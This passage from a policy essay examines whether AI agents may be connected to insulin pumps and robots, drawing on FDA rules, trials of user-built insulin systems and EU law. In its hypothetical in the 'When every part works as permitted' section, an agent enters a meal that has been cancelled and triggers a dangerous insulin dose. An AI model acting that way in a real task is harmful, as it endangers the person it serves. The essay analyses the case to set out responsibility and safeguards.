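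Wearers can therefore choose only among tested combinations, though this still gives them more freedom than a closed system. A pump manufacturer must have a procedure for sharing its interface specification, but the rule doesn't require it to share with everyone who asks. One company can also make both the pump and the dosing software, even though they belong to separate categories. A February 2026 FDA letter reproduced by Innolitics describes Medtronic dosing software that runs inside the pump.

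Clearance doesn't remove the risks. When FDA authorised the first product in this category of software, it warned that the software could order a wrong dose and that lost connections or security flaws could lead to incorrect delivery, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*.

### Systems that wearers built themselves

Wearers who wanted automation sooner organised under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting. Their first systems ran on consumer electronics, and later ones on phones. *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* estimates that there are more than 10,000 users. It explains that these systems differ from commercial ones in the choice of devices, the openness of their code and how far users can customise them.

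ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) summarises the best evidence, a randomised trial with 97 children and adults. In the trial, 44 participants used a version of AndroidAPS with a particular pump and sensor, and 53 used a pump and sensor without the automated system. The target range was 70 to 180 milligrams of sugar per decilitre of blood.

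| Group | Time in range at the start | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| User-built automated system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only | 57.7% | 54.5% |

The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours 21 minutes a day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 19 points. Neither group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition that too little insulin can cause. But with only 44 users, the true risk of such an event during the trial could have been as high as about 7%.

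The trial compared automation with no automation, so it doesn't show that user-built systems are better than commercial ones. All 44 users had the same software version, pump and sensor. At home, users can combine other devices and change the settings, and a good result for one combination doesn't show that another is safe.

Other studies are consistent with the trial but have weaker designs or fewer participants. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people for six months after they started using Loop. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%, but the study had no comparison group. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a four-week randomised trial with 20 adults, in which results with AndroidAPS were similar to those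 with commercial systems. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) used medical records of people aged 19 or under and found comparable blood-sugar control with user-built and commercial systems.

Some user-built systems can now also work without the wearer entering each meal. In a review, Lal and colleagues, who include developers of these systems, report preliminary results from the randomised CLOSE-IT trial. After 12 weeks, adults who had stopped entering meals had glucose levels in range 66% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, small enough to meet the trial's criterion for being no worse. When the review appeared in January 2026, no commercial system had clearance for use without meal entries.

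By then, FDA had cleared Tidepool Loop, a dosing program from this community, under its rules for interoperable parts. ACP notes that users of uncleared systems still depend on clinicians willing to learn about those systems. Someone whose doctor is unwilling may have to rely on advice from other users.

### How far the insulin record applies to AI agents

The insulin record is good evidence that a controller can be useful and reasonably safe without a manufacturer's approval, but much weaker evidence for letting anyone connect anything. The people Lum and colleagues followed had fairly good control of their blood sugar before they started, and had chosen to take on a complicated system. Dosing programs that failed early and never attracted users are also unlikely to appear in trials.

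The user-built dosing programs in these studies don't use a language model. They apply rules that anyone with the skill can inspect, and their inputs are numbers, such as sensor readings and past doses, instead of text. The trial also tested only one software version, whereas a company that hosts a language model may replace the model without any change to the device or the wearer's permission. The studies therefore provide no estimate of how often an AI agent would choose a harmful dose.

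An agent that calculated doses and commanded a pump would seem to fit FDA's definition of dosing software, and would then need clinical data. An agent could also influence the dose by entering a meal or changing a target in the wearer's app. The dosing software would treat these inputs as the wearer's own. The software's clearance provides little reassurance about this use, because the required usability study tests whether a person can operate the software safely. A manufacturer could reasonably ask for separate evidence before letting an agent make entries.

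Choosing settings may be a safer role for an agent. Lal and colleagues write that OpenAPS, the dosing method in AndroidAPS, has more adjustable settings than any other system, and that few specialists have the expertise to optimise them. An agent could suggest changes for a clinician to review. That would leave the dosing program in control and give the clinician time to catch a mistake.

How much weight an owner's preference deserves also depends on who could get hurt. An adult who connects an untested program to their own insulin pump mainly risks their own health. A hospital that connects one to a delivery robot puts patients and visitors at risk without asking them, so its preference should carry less weight than the pump wearer's.

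### Duties under US and European law

In the US, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers connected medical devices more generally. Manufacturers seeking authorisation must plan how they will find and fix security flaws after sale, and list the device's software components. Like the insulin rules, the section places duties on manufacturers but doesn't give owners a right to connect an agent.

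The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, but these don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and moved machinery to a separate set of rules.

| Example of a high-risk system | Source of the AI duties | They apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a water supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in a medical device that needs outside assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
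| Safety component in machinery that needs outside assessment | Requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

It isn't obvious whether an agent counts as a safety component. The amended definition covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's introduction, AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function. An agent that chooses a delivery robot's destinations appears to be automation, but the second part of the definition might cover it if a wrong choice could injure someone. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose agent that the owner adds after buying the robot is a component of the robot.

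For machinery, the European Commission must adopt requirements that match the AI Act's level of protection, including its duties on logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply fully to AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Under one of these requirements, connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer might cite this to justify refusing unknown agents. It could also comply by building limits into the machine that apply no matter what connects to it, which would leave the owner more choice.

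The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including robot vacuums and many industrial machines, but exempts medical devices covered by EU medical-device rules. Most of its duties have yet to take effect. If a high-risk AI system meets the Act's security requirements, the law also treats it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers those requirements.

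Companies still lack much of the detail they need to comply with the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published, which covers quality management. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties.

Under an exemption for systems already on sale, a company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the language model could completely change an agent's behaviour even if the rest of the product stayed the same, but the regulation's explanation of the exemption doesn't mention this case. Regulators should treat such a replacement as a significant change unless the company has evidence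 that the agent will behave at least as safely with the new language model.

### When every part works as permitted

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes lets an agent enter meals into her insulin app. The agent reads a message about dinner and enters 60 grams of carbohydrate. Her settings provide one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, so the dosing software orders

60 / 10 = 6 units

Her pump allows up to 10 units at a time and correctly delivers the six-unit dose. But the agent hasn't read a second message cancelling the dinner. If each unit lowers her blood sugar by 50 milligrams per decilitre, six units could lower it by as much as 300, and she started at 150. The software can reduce her background insulin but can't remove the dose, so she needs sugar quickly.

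The woman had approved the agent, the command was within her permissions and the pump was certified, but she was still in danger. The pump's manufacturer could say that the pump followed a valid order, the dosing software's manufacturer that the calculation was correct, and the agent's developer that the woman had given permission.

A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the harm and had reason to expect it. The pump's manufacturer had no information about dinner. The agent's developer should have expected plans to change, and could have made the agent wait until she confirmed that she was about to eat. If the dosing software's manufacturer advertised the agent as compatible, it shares the responsibility, because she relied on the manufacturer's judgment. She would bear more of it if she had turned off a confirmation step despite a clear warning, but a general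 permission she gave months earlier shouldn't make her responsible for every mistake. The law where she lives would determine who must pay.

The FDA requires the manufacturer of dosing software to have a plan for dividing responsibility for complaints, incident reports and investigations among the manufacturers of the connected devices. This makes it harder for each company to send a patient to another, though it doesn't determine who pays. If the system includes an agent, the plan should also cover the agent's developer and the company that supplies the language model.

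Investigators would need more records than FDA's rules require at a minimum.

| Question | Record that answers it | On FDA's minimum list? |
|---|---|---|
| How much insulin did she receive? | Pump deliveries | Yes |
| What did the software order? | Commands and confirmations | Yes |
| Did a connection fail or an alarm sound? | Connection events and alarms | Yes |
| Did she or the agent enter the meal? | A separate identity for the agent | No |
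| Why did the agent enter it? | The message and its provenance label | No |
| Which language model was running? | Version number | No |
| What had she allowed? | Her signed permission | No |

Investigators also have to put these records in order. If the phone's clock were two minutes ahead of the pump's, a cancellation that arrived one minute before the dose would appear to have arrived one minute after it, and the agent's developer would look blameless. If the app, dosing software and pump all record the same ID number for each command, investigators can compare the recorded times and work out how far apart the clocks were.

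The records would contain private messages, so companies shouldn't collect them all by default. The woman's phone could keep the text and send only a hash to the shared log. If she later released the message, investigators could check that nobody had altered it. She should also have her own copy of the full log, since a company under investigation may be reluctant to provide one.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

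Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five sensors, five dosing programs and five pumps make 125 possible systems. Five possible agents raise that to 625, and an update to any part could change the results. If regulators tested each of the 20 products against a published interface, they would need only 20 sets of tests. These could check whether a device rejects unknown controllers, handles values outside its limits and returns to a safe state when the link fails.

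Interface tests can't show whether a controller makes good decisions. In the pig study, one program controlled blood sugar much worse than the other, and a test of its messages to the pump might have revealed nothing wrong. Regulators would also need trials of each controller, but not with every device. They could choose the slowest pump and the least accurate sensor that the controller's specifications allow, since poor results are most likely with those. An agent would need new trials when its developer replaced the language model.

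Manufacturers would have little safety reason to refuse agents that passed these tests if those agents caused about as much harm as the ones manufacturers had approved themselves. If the approved agents caused much less harm, there would be a strong case for leaving the decision with manufacturers. Comparing the two groups would take a lot of incident data, because serious harm is rare. If approved controllers led to one severe case of low blood sugar per 100 years of use, and other controllers led to two, researchers would need about 2,350 years of use in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 44 users in the randomised trial provided about 20 years in total.

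If the 10,000 or more people who use user-built systems all reported both their incidents and their time on the system, they could provide 2,350 years of use in about three months. Researchers would need both because they can't calculate an accident rate without knowing how long people used each combination. They would also have to allow for differences between people who build their own systems and people who buy one. A register for robots would similarly need to record hours of operation, the agent and its version, and the device it controlled.

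The data should also include harm caused by refusing access. In the randomised trial, the group without automation spent over three hours less per day in the target range, a harm that no accident register would have recorded.
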